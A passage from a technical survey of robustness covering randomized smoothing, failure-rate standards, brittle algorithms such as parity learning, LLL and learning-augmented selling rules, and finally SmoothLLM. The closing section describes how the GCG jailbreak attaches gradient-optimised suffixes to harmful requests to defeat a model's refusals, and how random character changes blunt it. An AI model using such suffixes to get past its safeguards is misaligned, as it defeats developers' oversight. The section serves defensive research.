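The original image may be much further from any error. Suppose a classifier is correct inside a sphere centred on the image and wrong outside it. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all noisy copies lie in a thin shell about 388s from the image. If the sphere's radius is about 389.6s, about 1% of the copies fall outside. The median copy is then only about 1.6s from an error, as the theorem requires, while the original is 389.6s away. The original may also be much closer to an error than the formula suggests, because a tiny error region right beside it adds almost nothing to the failure rate.

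One MNIST classifier, produced by adversarial training, departs clearly from the half-space picture. Adversarial training searches for a damaging change to each training image and trains the network on the altered image. The resulting classifier resists small changes to every pixel but is worse than an ordinary one under Gaussian noise. At a noise scale of 0.3, its accuracy is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary classifier. The likely reason is that it learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes to clean digits but helps little against larger noise.

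Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy under noise, as the isoperimetric inequality suggests it should, but it did not help with every kind of change. On images with heavily altered contrast, the ordinary network was right 85.7% of the time, the adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained on Gaussian noise of scale 0.1 only 19.4%. Another network, trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, scored 57% on images with strong Gaussian noise but 10% when the same noisy images were saved as compressed JPEG files. The compression was barely visible and had not been chosen to cause errors. A low failure rate under one distribution of changes may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate under another.

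Measuring the failure rate under random noise is still a quick way to catch false claims about worst-case robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that stronger attacks had already broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Those defences had made errors harder for a particular search to find without moving them further from the original images. Any result that rests on an attack has the same problem, because a failed attack does not rule out nearby errors that another attack could find.

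### Randomized smoothing

A certificate avoids that problem by proving that no change within a given size alters the output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one from the failure rate under noise. Others had proposed the method before them, with weaker guarantees. It replaces a classifier's answer on an image with a vote over noisy copies, in five steps:

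1. Train a base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of scale s, so that it can recognise noisy pictures.
2. Run it on a small number of noisy copies of the image (100 in their experiments) and take the most common label as the candidate.
3. Run it on many fresh noisy copies (100,000) and count how often the candidate appears.
4. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the candidate's true share of the vote, with a chance of at most 0.1% that the bound is wrong.
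5. If p is one half or less, give no answer. Otherwise return the candidate, together with the certified radius R = s·Φ⁻¹(p).

The voted label is then the same for every image within Euclidean distance R of the original. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. This formula is for two classes. With more classes, one can still use it by treating all the other labels as one, or get a larger radius from a separate upper bound p′ on the runner-up's share: R = (s/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)).

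The proof imagines the least favourable base classifier. All that is known is that it gives the candidate label to a share p of the noisy copies around x. An adversary now shifts the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers with the share p around x, the one that loses the most votes after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to

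Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/s),

which stays above one half as long as the length of δ is below s·Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same share does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond R.

As in smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the input before random noise is added. Spielman and Teng assumed that the noise occurs naturally, whereas here the defender adds it. The result also answers, for Gaussian noise, the question Manthey and Reischuk asked about good inputs to search trees. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an image, shifting the image by 0.5s raises that rate to at most 3.4%, and shifting it by s raises it to at most 9.2%. No such general limit held for the balanced trees, where the loss depended on the size of the tree.

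The certificate protects only the voted label. The base classifier on its own may still have an adversarial example very close to the image. The certificate also guarantees that the label stays the same, which is no help if it was wrong to begin with. For this reason Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the voted label is both correct and certified to a given radius. Their ImageNet results in 2019 were:

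| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1 can move one brightness value across its whole range, or move each of 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the picture, so ordinary accuracy decreases from the top of the table to the bottom. Researchers later protected language models with similar votes over altered copies of a prompt.

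The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. Suppose the base classifier gives every image the same label, so that the true radius is infinite. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the lower bound on the share is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the certified radius is 3.81s. Reaching 5s would take about 24 million unanimous votes. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 votes took 110 seconds on the hardware Cohen and colleagues used. A prediction without a certificate, using 100 votes, took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of pictures.

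### How dimension limits the certificate

Euclidean length suits Gaussian noise, but much of the research on attacks instead limits the largest change to any single brightness value. A certificate for one measure converts poorly to the other. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by one level out of 255 gives a Euclidean length of 388/255, or 1.52. The radius of 1.16 in the example is too small to cover even this invisible change.

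*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) showed that a different kind of noise is unlikely to solve the problem, though Cohen and colleagues had suspected that one would. For an image of d values, any noise that protects every base classifier against changes of up to ε in each value must scale in proportion to √d·ε. For a photograph and a limit of 8 levels out of 255, √d·ε is about 12 times the whole brightness range. This figure is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves a constant factor open, but noise anywhere near that level would obscure the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that, for measures of change like this one, the guarantee from Gaussian noise already depends on dimension in essentially the best possible way.

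Both results apply to methods that assume nothing about the base classifier except how it votes. A method that uses a particular network's internal structure could in principle do better, although in 2019 such methods did not work on networks large enough for ImageNet.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is when changes are measured by Euclidean length. Cohen and colleagues point out that their formula does not contain d, and that a high-resolution picture stays recognisable under more noise than a small one, so s can increase with resolution. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that noise in high dimensions inevitably damages accuracy and that the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the dimension grows. It proposes adding the noise in lower-dimensional spaces and proves that this gives a Euclidean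 certificate for the original image.

### Standards between the average and the worst case

Certificates take a lot of computation, and they can't be obtained for many images that no known attack can get misclassified. Several groups have therefore looked for standards that are stricter than average accuracy under noise but don't require every change to be harmless.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring a network's failure rate, even when it is extremely small. Their example is a network that identifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The manufacturer needs to know whether the risk is acceptable. A yes-or-no test of perfection is of little use for this, because the network will almost certainly be imperfect and will probably be too large for such a proof anyway.

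Plain sampling is too slow for measuring rare failures. If one change in a million causes a failure, seeing about 100 failures takes about 100 million random draws. Webb and colleagues used adaptive multi-level splitting, which approaches the failures in stages. It needs a measure of how close each changed image is to failing, such as the highest wrong label's score minus the right label's score.

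The algorithm first draws a set of random changes and keeps, say, the tenth that come closest to failing. It copies these until the set is full again, then moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that would leave the copy further from failing than all the changes it kept. It then keeps the closest tenth of the new set and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth, so it takes about six rounds to reach failures with a probability of one in a million. If the estimate falls below a preset minimum before the algorithm reaches a failure, it stops and reports a failure rate of zero, which is a statistical estimate and doesn't prove that no failures exist.

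Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale instead of a single measure. Raise the loss from each random change to a power t, take the average, and then take the t-th root:

(E[loss^t])^(1/t).

At t = 1 this is the ordinary average. As t grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the largest remains (ignoring changes with zero probability). If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the failure rate is 1%, the measure is 0.01 at t = 1, 0.1 at t = 2, 0.63 at t = 10 and 0.95 at t = 100. Robey and colleagues object that the measure is hard to compute during training and that no particular value of t has a clear meaning for robustness.

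Their own standard, which accepts an input if its failure rate is at most a tolerance ρ, is easier to interpret. To train for it, they draw random changes to each image and minimise the average loss over roughly the worst fraction ρ of those changes. Financial analysts use the same tail average, called "conditional value at risk", to measure risk.

Robey and colleagues also explain why the task becomes so much easier when a small fraction of changes, the tolerance, is allowed to cause errors. In their setting, a linear classifier separates two classes of data, each a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and an input can change by any amount up to a length ε. An input must be at least ε from the boundary to withstand every change, but only about 2.33·ε/√d away to withstand 99% of them, because random changes usually move it very little towards the boundary. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, that distance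 is about 4% of ε, and a tolerance of one in a million raises it to only about 9%. They prove that, in this setting, the loss of accuracy from requiring robustness disappears as the dimension grows for any fixed tolerance above zero, but not when the tolerance is zero.

### The objection from search

The same calculation shows that a standard that tolerates a small fraction of failures is easy to meet in high dimensions, because an input can be very close to an error and still pass. A search may easily find the tolerated failures. Multi-level splitting is one such search. It finds one-in-a-million failures in a few rounds and outputs them as examples, using only the network's scores. A search that follows the gradient of the loss has even more information.

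Experiments by Robey and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show how large the difference can be. They limited every change to 8 levels out of 255 per pixel value and used projected gradient descent as the attack.

| Training method | Correct on unchanged images | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Rice and colleagues' sliding scale | 85.07% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
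| Adversarial training (best of five variants under attack) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Robey and colleagues' network did best against random changes and worst against the attack. At least 87.8% of the test images met the 99% standard but could still be misclassified after a change of the permitted size. On MNIST, the failure rates under random changes could not have predicted the accuracies under attack. Their method and a standard form of adversarial training scored almost the same against random changes, 98.54% and 98.34%, but their accuracies under attack were 26% and 94%.

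Robey and colleagues themselves report the accuracies under attack, and present their method as a balance between two goals, not as a defence against a determined attacker. They also show that a smaller ρ improves accuracy under attack and lowers it on unchanged images. Their network is a good choice for someone who faces only random errors of this kind. The adversarially trained network is better if attacks are expected, although it loses nine percentage points of accuracy on unchanged images and still misclassifies half of the images under attack.

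## Guarantees that need exact data or exact predictions, 2021 to 2026

When Gaussian noise is added to an image, a small change to the image can raise the failure rate only by a limited amount. Some algorithms have no such limit. They are fast or close to optimal when their input is exactly right, but lose this guarantee when the input contains an error too small to notice. Researchers call such guarantees brittle. Recent work has found them in algorithms that learn a hidden rule from noise-free examples, where the input being changed is the training set, and in algorithms that act on a forecast.

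### Parity learning

In the parity problem, someone secretly picks some of the n positions in a string of bits. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to find the positions.

Let s₁ be 1 if the first position is one of the secret ones and 0 if it isn't, and define s₂, s₃ and so on in the same way. Every example then gives a linear equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three positions, and the strings 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0:

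- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the secret positions are the first and the third. This is Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. It takes about n³ steps for n unknowns and needs only slightly more than n random examples.

If the last label is flipped from 0 to 1, the same steps give s₃ = 0, s₂ = 1 and s₁ = 0, which is wrong in every position. Nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake, because the altered equations also have a solution.

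If 1% of labels are flipped at random, a batch of 100 equations contains no flipped labels with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The learner can keep drawing new batches and check each answer on further examples, since the true positions predict 99% of the labels and wrong ones only about half. This takes about three batches on average with 100 unknowns, about 23,000 with 1,000, and more than 10⁴³ with 10,000. Retrying is therefore practical only if fewer than about one label in n is flipped, where n is the number of unknowns. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed share of flipped labels, and some cryptographic schemes rely on the assumption that none exists.

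Many learning methods tolerate noise because they use only averages over many examples, which a few wrong labels hardly change. On parities these methods fail even with perfect labels. With two or more secret positions, the label is uncorrelated with each individual bit and with every combination of bits except the right one. Gaussian elimination succeeds because it uses the exact value of each label, so it can't tolerate errors. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2022) lists several families of algorithms whose failure researchers treat as evidence that a problem is hard. All of them fail on noise-free parities, even though Gaussian elimination solves these easily.

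### Finding whole numbers in exact decimals

Lattice reduction plays a similar role for real numbers. Suppose someone picks the whole numbers a = 3 and b = 5 and publishes only the value of a + b√2, which is 10.0710678. Any other pair that matches all seven decimals contains a number in the millions, so the small pair can be identified. But if the published value is rounded to 10.1, then 20 − 7√2 = 10.1005 fits better than 3 + 5√2 = 10.0711, and the original pair can no longer be recovered.

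The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, performs this kind of search for many numbers at once. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors. To look for a relation k₁t₁ + … + kₘtₘ = 0 between known numbers t₁, …, tₘ, one sets up the lattice so that each choice of whole numbers corresponds to the vector

(k₁, …, kₘ, N·(k₁t₁ + … + kₘtₘ)),

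where N is enormous. This vector is short only if the whole numbers are small and the sum is almost exactly zero, so a hidden relation appears as an unusually short vector.

Finding the shortest vector in a lattice seems to take exponential time. LLL runs in polynomial time, but the vector it finds may be longer than the shortest by a factor that grows exponentially with the dimension. LLL still finds the hidden relation if every unrelated vector is longer than the hidden one by more than that factor, which requires a very large N and many correct digits. Any error in the digits is multiplied by N, so even a tiny error can make the hidden vector long.

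### Noise in the data points

Zadik and colleagues used LLL to separate two clusters of points in d dimensions. Each point has a hidden sign x, either +1 or −1, and its coordinate along a hidden direction u is exactly x. Its coordinates in the directions perpendicular to u are Gaussian noise, so the clusters are two parallel sheets with no thickness. The task is to find u and the signs.

The reduction to whole numbers takes only a few lines. Any d + 1 points z₁, …, z_(d+1) in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so linear algebra gives numbers λᵢ, not all zero, with

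λ₁z₁ + … + λ_(d+1)z_(d+1) = 0.

Taking the coordinate along u on both sides gives

λ₁x₁ + … + λ_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0.

The λᵢ are known and the signs are whole numbers, so LLL can find the signs. The direction u then follows from linear equations.

In 1,000 dimensions the method needs 1,001 points, while earlier polynomial-time methods needed on the order of a million. With 999 points, no method is guaranteed to find the direction more than half the time.

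Zadik and colleagues call the algorithm "brittle to the specifics of the model". If the sheets have even a slight thickness, such as 1/d², the second sum is no longer zero and the method fails. They add that every existing LLL-based algorithm for statistical problems has this weakness. A similar algorithm by Diakonikolas and Kane tolerates exponentially small noise, but it needs 2d points.

The loss from noise depends on the problem. For two clusters, an older method that needs about d² points works under more general conditions, so noise mainly increases the number of points needed. A related problem has many parallel, equally spaced sheets instead of two. LLL solves it when the sheets have no thickness. With a thickness of 1/d^C, for some constant C, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, provided that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. This assumption is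 unproven, but cryptographers generally believe it, and the security of lattice-based encryption depends on it.

### Noise in the labels

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied a problem in which the data points are exact and only the labels contain errors. Each point x comes from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and its label is

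cos(2πγ⟨w, x⟩) + error.

Here w is a hidden direction, ⟨w, x⟩ is the point's coordinate along it, and γ is the frequency of the wave. The error can be any value of size at most β, and an adversary may choose it.

Without errors, LLL again finds the answer. The inverse cosine of a label gives γ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ up to an unknown sign and an unknown number of whole turns, so γ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = ±aᵢ + kᵢ, where aᵢ is known and kᵢ is a whole number. Since d + 1 points are linearly dependent, the same method with λᵢ produces a relation with whole-number coefficients between the known numbers λᵢaᵢ and λᵢ. LLL finds the signs and the turns, and a linear system then gives w up to its sign, which the cosine does not determine.

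How hard the problem is depends on the size of the errors:

| Largest error β in a label | What is possible | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Nothing, because an adversary can set every label to zero | Proof |
| Below a small constant | An exponential-time algorithm succeeds with polynomially many examples | Proof |
| 1/d^C, for any constant C | No polynomial-time algorithm succeeds if γ is at least 2√d | Proof that assumes lattice problems are hard |
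| About e^(−d³) or less | LLL succeeds in polynomial time with d + 1 examples | Proof |

The exponent in the last row leaves out logarithmic factors. If constants are ignored too, the error in ten dimensions must be below e^(−1000), which has 434 zeros after the decimal point. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding the labels would introduce more error than the proof allows. The algorithm may tolerate larger errors in practice.

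Song and colleagues prove the hardness result by a reduction that turns any polynomial-time learner for this problem into a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for finding nearly shortest vectors in every lattice. The learner only has to do slightly better than always guessing the average label. Earlier lower bounds were unconditional but covered only restricted methods, such as training by gradient descent. LLL is not one of those methods and works on perfect labels, although the earlier bounds held even without noise and so suggested that no standard method would.

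When a hardness proof relies on errors chosen by an adversary, the adversary might be the whole source of the difficulty. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) rules this out for a basic kind of neural network, which sums simple units that each output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. It proves that random Gaussian noise of size 1/d^C in the labels is enough to make learning hard, under the same lattice assumption and for networks with somewhat more than √d units. The proof adds extra Gaussian noise to hide the pattern of the adversary's errors. It also constructs a network that matches a periodic zigzag exactly over a long interval, so learning the network is as hard as learning the zigzag.

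The theorem rules out an efficient algorithm that learns every network of this kind, including specially constructed ones, but training ordinary networks on noisy data may still be possible. Efficient algorithms exist for networks whose weights satisfy certain conditions, and researchers expect most of these algorithms to tolerate a little noise. Earlier papers had shown, under other cryptographic assumptions, that networks with two or more hidden layers are hard to learn even without noise.

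Li and colleagues leave open whether some brittle algorithm could learn one-hidden-layer networks when the noise is exponentially small. They doubt such an algorithm would be useful in practice, because real data always contains more noise than that.

### Algorithms that use a prediction

Many algorithms must act before they have seen their whole input. A learning-augmented algorithm receives a prediction about the unseen part, usually from a machine-learning model, with no guarantee that the prediction is correct.

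Searching a sorted list shows how such an algorithm can lose its advantage gradually. Ordinary binary search takes about 20 comparisons to find an item among a million. If a model predicts the item's position, the search can start there and look 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away until it passes the item, then use binary search within the last gap. This takes about nine comparisons if the prediction is wrong by ten places, and about 21 if it's wrong by 1,000, which is no better than ordinary binary search. *Learning-Augmented Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (Angelopoulos and Simon, 2025) uses binary search as its introductory example, in which the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the prediction error instead of the logarithm of the list's length.

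Researchers judge these algorithms by three criteria, which Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define for costs. For an algorithm that tries to obtain a high payoff, performance is the share of the best possible payoff that it obtains:

- Consistency, c, is the guaranteed share when the prediction is exactly right.
- Robustness, r, is the guaranteed share whatever the prediction.
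- Smoothness means that the guarantee decreases gradually as the prediction error grows.

Robustness in this sense is a guaranteed minimum for arbitrarily bad predictions and does not specifically describe performance under small errors. Smoothness is the criterion closest to the stability of a best-case input. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm has better consistency without worse robustness, or better robustness without worse consistency. It is brittle if its guarantee drops to r at any prediction error above zero.

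### A seller with a price forecast

In the one-max-search problem, a seller with one item sees a series of prices, one at a time, and must accept or reject each price before seeing the next. If the seller accepts none, the item sells for the last price. In this example every price is between 1 and 100, so the last price may be as low as 1.

Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to accept the first price of at least 10, the square root of 100. If a price reaches 10, the seller gets at least 10, and the highest price is at most 100. If no price does, the seller gets at least 1, and the highest price is below 10. Either way, the seller is guaranteed at least 10% of the highest price.

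Suppose a model predicts that the highest price will be 50, and the seller decides to wait for 50. If the price rises to 49.99 and then collapses to 1, the seller rejects 49.99 and ends up with 1. The forecast is off by only 0.02%, but the seller gets 2% of the highest price.

More cautious rules accept a price below the forecast, and *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021) showed how good such a rule can be. Suppose the forecast is 100 and the seller accepts the first price of at least t. If prices climb slowly to 100, the seller gets t, or t/100 of the highest price. If they climb to just below t and then collapse to 1, the seller gets about 1/t of the highest price. So c, the share guaranteed when the forecast is right, is at most t/100, and r, the share guaranteed when it's wrong, is at most 1/t. Their product can't exceed 1/100. A seller who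 wants to guarantee half of the highest price when the forecast is right can therefore guarantee at most 2% of it when the forecast is wrong.

The 2021 paper gives a rule that achieves this optimal pair. The seller's threshold rises linearly from 2 to about 25.5 as the forecast rises from 2 towards 50, and it is 50 for all forecasts of 50 or more. At a forecast of 49.99, the seller therefore accepts any price above about 25.5. At a forecast of 50, the seller waits for 50, so a highest price of 49.99 again leads to a sale at 1. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, proved in general that this rule is brittle.

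For small errors, though, the failure occurs only near one particular forecast. If the forecast is 60, the threshold is still 50, so the highest price would have to be about 17% below the forecast to cause a failure. If forecasts are at most 1% too high, only those from 50 to about 50.5 can lead to failure, or about one in 200 if forecasts are spread evenly over the whole range. Failures may therefore be rare even though the guarantee has collapsed. An adversary who can influence the forecast or the prices could aim for that range.

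### Selling in portions

In the one-way trading problem, the seller can sell part of the stock at each price. This raises the guarantee without a forecast from 10% to about 28%, again for prices between 1 and 100. But *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for this problem is brittle.

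At the last price just below the forecast, a trader who promises a share r must have sold enough to get that share even if the price collapses immediately. If the trader has sold more than this minimum, a second trader could sell only the minimum at that price and the rest at the predicted price, which is higher. The second trader would still keep the promise and would do strictly better whenever the forecast is right, so the first trader's method isn't Pareto-optimal. A Pareto-optimal trader must therefore sell only the minimum, and gets exactly r if the price then collapses just before reaching the forecast.

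The loss is smaller here than for the seller of a single item, whose guarantee fell from 50% to 2%. Suppose a trader promises at least r = 25% of the best possible result and has a forecast peak price of 100. To keep the promise, the trader must sell about 87% of the stock as the price rises, which leaves 13% to sell at 100. If the forecast is right, the trader gets 37.5% of the best possible result. If the price peaks at 99.99 and then collapses, the trader gets 25%, less than the 28% available without a forecast. As with the fragile search trees, an algorithm can be called "brittle" whether its loss is small or large.

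Some optimal rules for a single item avoid this problem because the seller can't hold back a portion for the predicted price. At a forecast of 100, the optimal threshold is 50, and a peak of 99.99 still brings in at least 50. At lower forecasts, a range of thresholds satisfies both guarantees, and the 2021 rule uses one with a jump.

### Repairing the seller's rule

Benomar and Perchet fix this by randomising the threshold. For forecasts of 50 or more, the seller uses 50·e^(−ρU), where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and ρ controls the spread. With ρ = 0.5, the threshold falls between 30.3 and 50. If the price peaks at 49.99, the seller misses it only if the threshold is between 49.99 and 50, which has a probability of about 0.04%, whereas a seller using the fixed threshold would certainly miss it. As in randomized smoothing, the user of the algorithm adds the noise and the adversary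 can't predict it.

Using a random threshold multiplies both guarantees by (1 − e^(−ρ))/ρ, which is 0.79 for ρ = 0.5. Consistency then decreases from 50% to 39% and robustness from 2% to 1.6%. With a smaller ρ, this loss is smaller, but the guarantee decreases faster as the forecast error grows. Both guarantees hold only on average over the random threshold, and a seller with one item draws the threshold only once, so the seller's result can fall below them.

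Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, found a fix that keeps both guarantees without randomness. They describe all thresholds that achieve the optimal pair of guarantees and choose a family with an adjustable slope. The smoothest member continues the straight line, rising from 25.5 at a forecast of 50 to 50 at a forecast of 100. There is no jump, so a seller with a forecast of 50 and a peak of 49.99 gets at least 25.5.

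Let E be the smaller of the forecast and the highest price, divided by the larger, so that a perfect forecast has E = 1. For prices between 1 and θ, the seller's share of the highest price is at least

max(r, c·E^s), with s = ln θ/ln(1/c) − 2,

or s = 1 if the formula gives a smaller value. In the example, s is about 4.6.

| Accuracy E of the forecast | 2021 rule, c = 50% | Gradual rule, c = 50% | Gradual rule, c = 90% |
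|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 48% | 59% |
| 0.90 | 2% | 31% | 1.1% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 2% | 1.1% |

The last column shows that relying more on the forecast makes the guarantee fall faster as the error grows. With c = 90%, s is about 42, and an error of 10% is enough to reduce the guarantee to its minimum. Benomar and colleagues prove that no Pareto-optimal rule can have a smaller exponent when r is at most θ^(−2/3). That limit is 4.6% here, so the result applies to both gradual rules in the table. The steep decline is therefore unavoidable if near-perfect forecasts are to give near-perfect results.

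The gradual rule also earns less than the 2021 rule on some correct forecasts, a loss that the two headline guarantees don't measure. If the forecast is exactly 50 and prices rise slowly to 50, the 2021 rule sells at 50 and the gradual rule at 25.5. Both have a consistency of 50% because consistency measures the worst case over all correct forecasts, which is a forecast of 100. A seller who often receives very accurate forecasts near 50 could do much better with the 2021 rule.

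Benomar and colleagues also tested both rules on random ten-week periods of Bitcoin prices from 2020 to 2024. Their forecasts mixed the true highest price with the highest price of the previous ten weeks. As the forecasts got worse, the 2021 rule's performance quickly fell to its guaranteed minimum, while the gradual rule's declined slowly. To make the test harder, they replaced the last price of a period with the lowest price in the whole data set three times out of four, and they recorded the worst result among 100 periods. The test therefore shows how the rules behave in a crash rather than what they would earn in ordinary trading.

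### Repairing the trader's algorithm

In one-way trading, an algorithm can avoid a brittle guarantee only by giving up Pareto-optimality. Elenter and colleagues let the user decide how, by dividing the range of possible peak prices into intervals and stating the minimum share of the peak price wanted in each. For example, the user might ask for a high share if the peak is within 10% of the forecast and 25% otherwise. Their algorithm checks whether any trading strategy can meet these demands and, if so, produces one.

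One experiment compared the new algorithm with the Pareto-optimal one on 100 artificial price series in which the price climbs steadily and then collapses, with peaks within 10% of the forecast. The new algorithm did 20% to 50% better when the peak was below the forecast and 10% to 20% worse when it was above, with an average gain of 22%. On 20 series of real Bitcoin prices, the new algorithm did better in 12, mostly by 15% to 30%, and worse in 8, by about 10% at most. It also does worse when the forecast is exactly right, because the Pareto-optimal algorithm is by definition the best possible in that case.

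The method requires the user to know what to ask for. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, object that the method provides no way to compare two algorithms. They note that Pareto-optimal algorithms take the greatest possible risk on the forecast being perfect, while algorithms designed for a fixed margin of error take the least. Their alternative starts from a probability distribution for the true value and optimises the average of the worst outcomes, the same tail average that Robey and colleagues used to train image classifiers. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much of the tail counts: at 0 the algorithm maximises its ordinary expected result, and close to 1 it optimises for the worst value the distribution allows. This approach requires a reasonable distribution, which a single forecast doesn't supply.

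### Deadlines, searches and ski rental

Contract scheduling has the same weakness as one-way trading, and the reason is easy to see. A computer performs a series of runs, each of which produces a result only when it finishes, and longer runs give better results. Someone will interrupt the computer at an unknown time. A good strategy is to make each run twice as long as the one before. If the interruption is forecast to come after 100 minutes, the computer can schedule runs of …, 12.5, 25 and 50 minutes, so that the last one finishes exactly on time. If the interruption comes after 99 minutes instead, the 50-minute run is lost and the best result comes from the 25-minute run. Elenter and colleagues report that every schedule with the best possible pair of guarantees is brittle in this way.

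The obvious remedy is to make the runs 10% shorter, so that the last one takes 45 minutes and ends at minute 90. The schedule then tolerates an interruption up to 10% early, but loses five minutes of useful running time if the forecast is right. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that such margins have to be known or guessed in advance and are inefficient when forecasts are very accurate.

Adding a random margin can also work. Benomar and Perchet consider someone searching for an object on a long straight road, with a forecast of its position. In the best-known strategy, the searcher turns around exactly at the predicted point. With one choice of settings, the searcher walks at most three times the direct distance if the forecast is right, but up to nine times if the object lies just beyond the turning point. If the searcher adds a random extra distance, 10% on average, the expected walk is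 at most 3.2 times the direct distance for a perfect forecast and at most 4.4 times for a forecast that is 1% too short. The upper limit of nine times stays the same.

Other problems require almost no sacrifice. In the ski-rental problem, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. One Pareto-optimal rule is to buy on day 50 if the forecast is for 100 days or more, and otherwise on day 200. The skier pays at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right and at most 3 times if it's wrong. If the forecast is 101 days and the season lasts 99, the skier pays 150 instead of 99. That is 1.52 times the lowest cost, barely above the 1.5 guaranteed for a correct forecast. The error does little harm because renting and buying cost nearly the same when the season lasts about 100 days. In one-max-search, by contrast, just missing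 the threshold can mean a sale at the lowest price.

A smaller trade-off remains even in ski rental. If the forecast is for a short season, the skier could buy on day 100 instead of day 200 without changing the guarantees of 1.5 and 3. But if the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 101, buying on day 100 costs 200 when 100 would have been enough, while waiting until day 200 costs only 101. Buying earlier is better when the forecast is badly wrong, because in a very long season it costs 200 instead of 300. Benomar and Perchet show that the smoothest rule is therefore worse on average if the forecast points to the right choice only with some fixed probability.

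All these guarantees depend on a numerical measure of the forecast's error, such as a price difference or a number of days. Zhao and colleagues point out that free text from a language model has no standard error measure. A program can use such text as a prediction, but it has no guarantee of consistency or robustness until someone defines what counts as an error and proves a new theorem.

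## Random copies of a prompt as a defence, 2023 to 2026

Some prompts that defeat a language model's refusals are as fragile as the linear programs that slow down the simplex method. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that these prompts often stop working when a few of their characters change at random. The developer wants these prompts to fail, so can add noise on purpose.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Robey and colleagues mainly studied jailbreaks from GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a program that adds a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request. GCG uses the model's gradients to improve the suffix step by step, making about 256,000 queries at the default settings. The finished suffix is often gibberish, and its effect depends on the exact characters.

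On the open models Vicuna and Llama 2, randomly changing 5% to 20% of a suffix's characters cut the attack's success rate by at least half at nearly every setting. Robey and colleagues also report success rates below 1% after changing 10% of the characters, but that seems too low for a single altered copy. When they ran their defence on Vicuna with two copies and changed 10% of the characters in each, 13.9% of attacks still succeeded. With two copies the defence fails only if both replies are harmful, so at least 13.9% of individual copies must have produced replies that counted as harmful. An appendix suggests that the figure below 1% comes from runs with up to ten copies.

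### The procedure

SmoothLLM works in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each. The changes can replace scattered characters, replace one continuous block, or insert new characters.
2. Send every copy to the model.
3. Have a judge (a list of typical refusal phrases, or another model) label each reply harmful or harmless.
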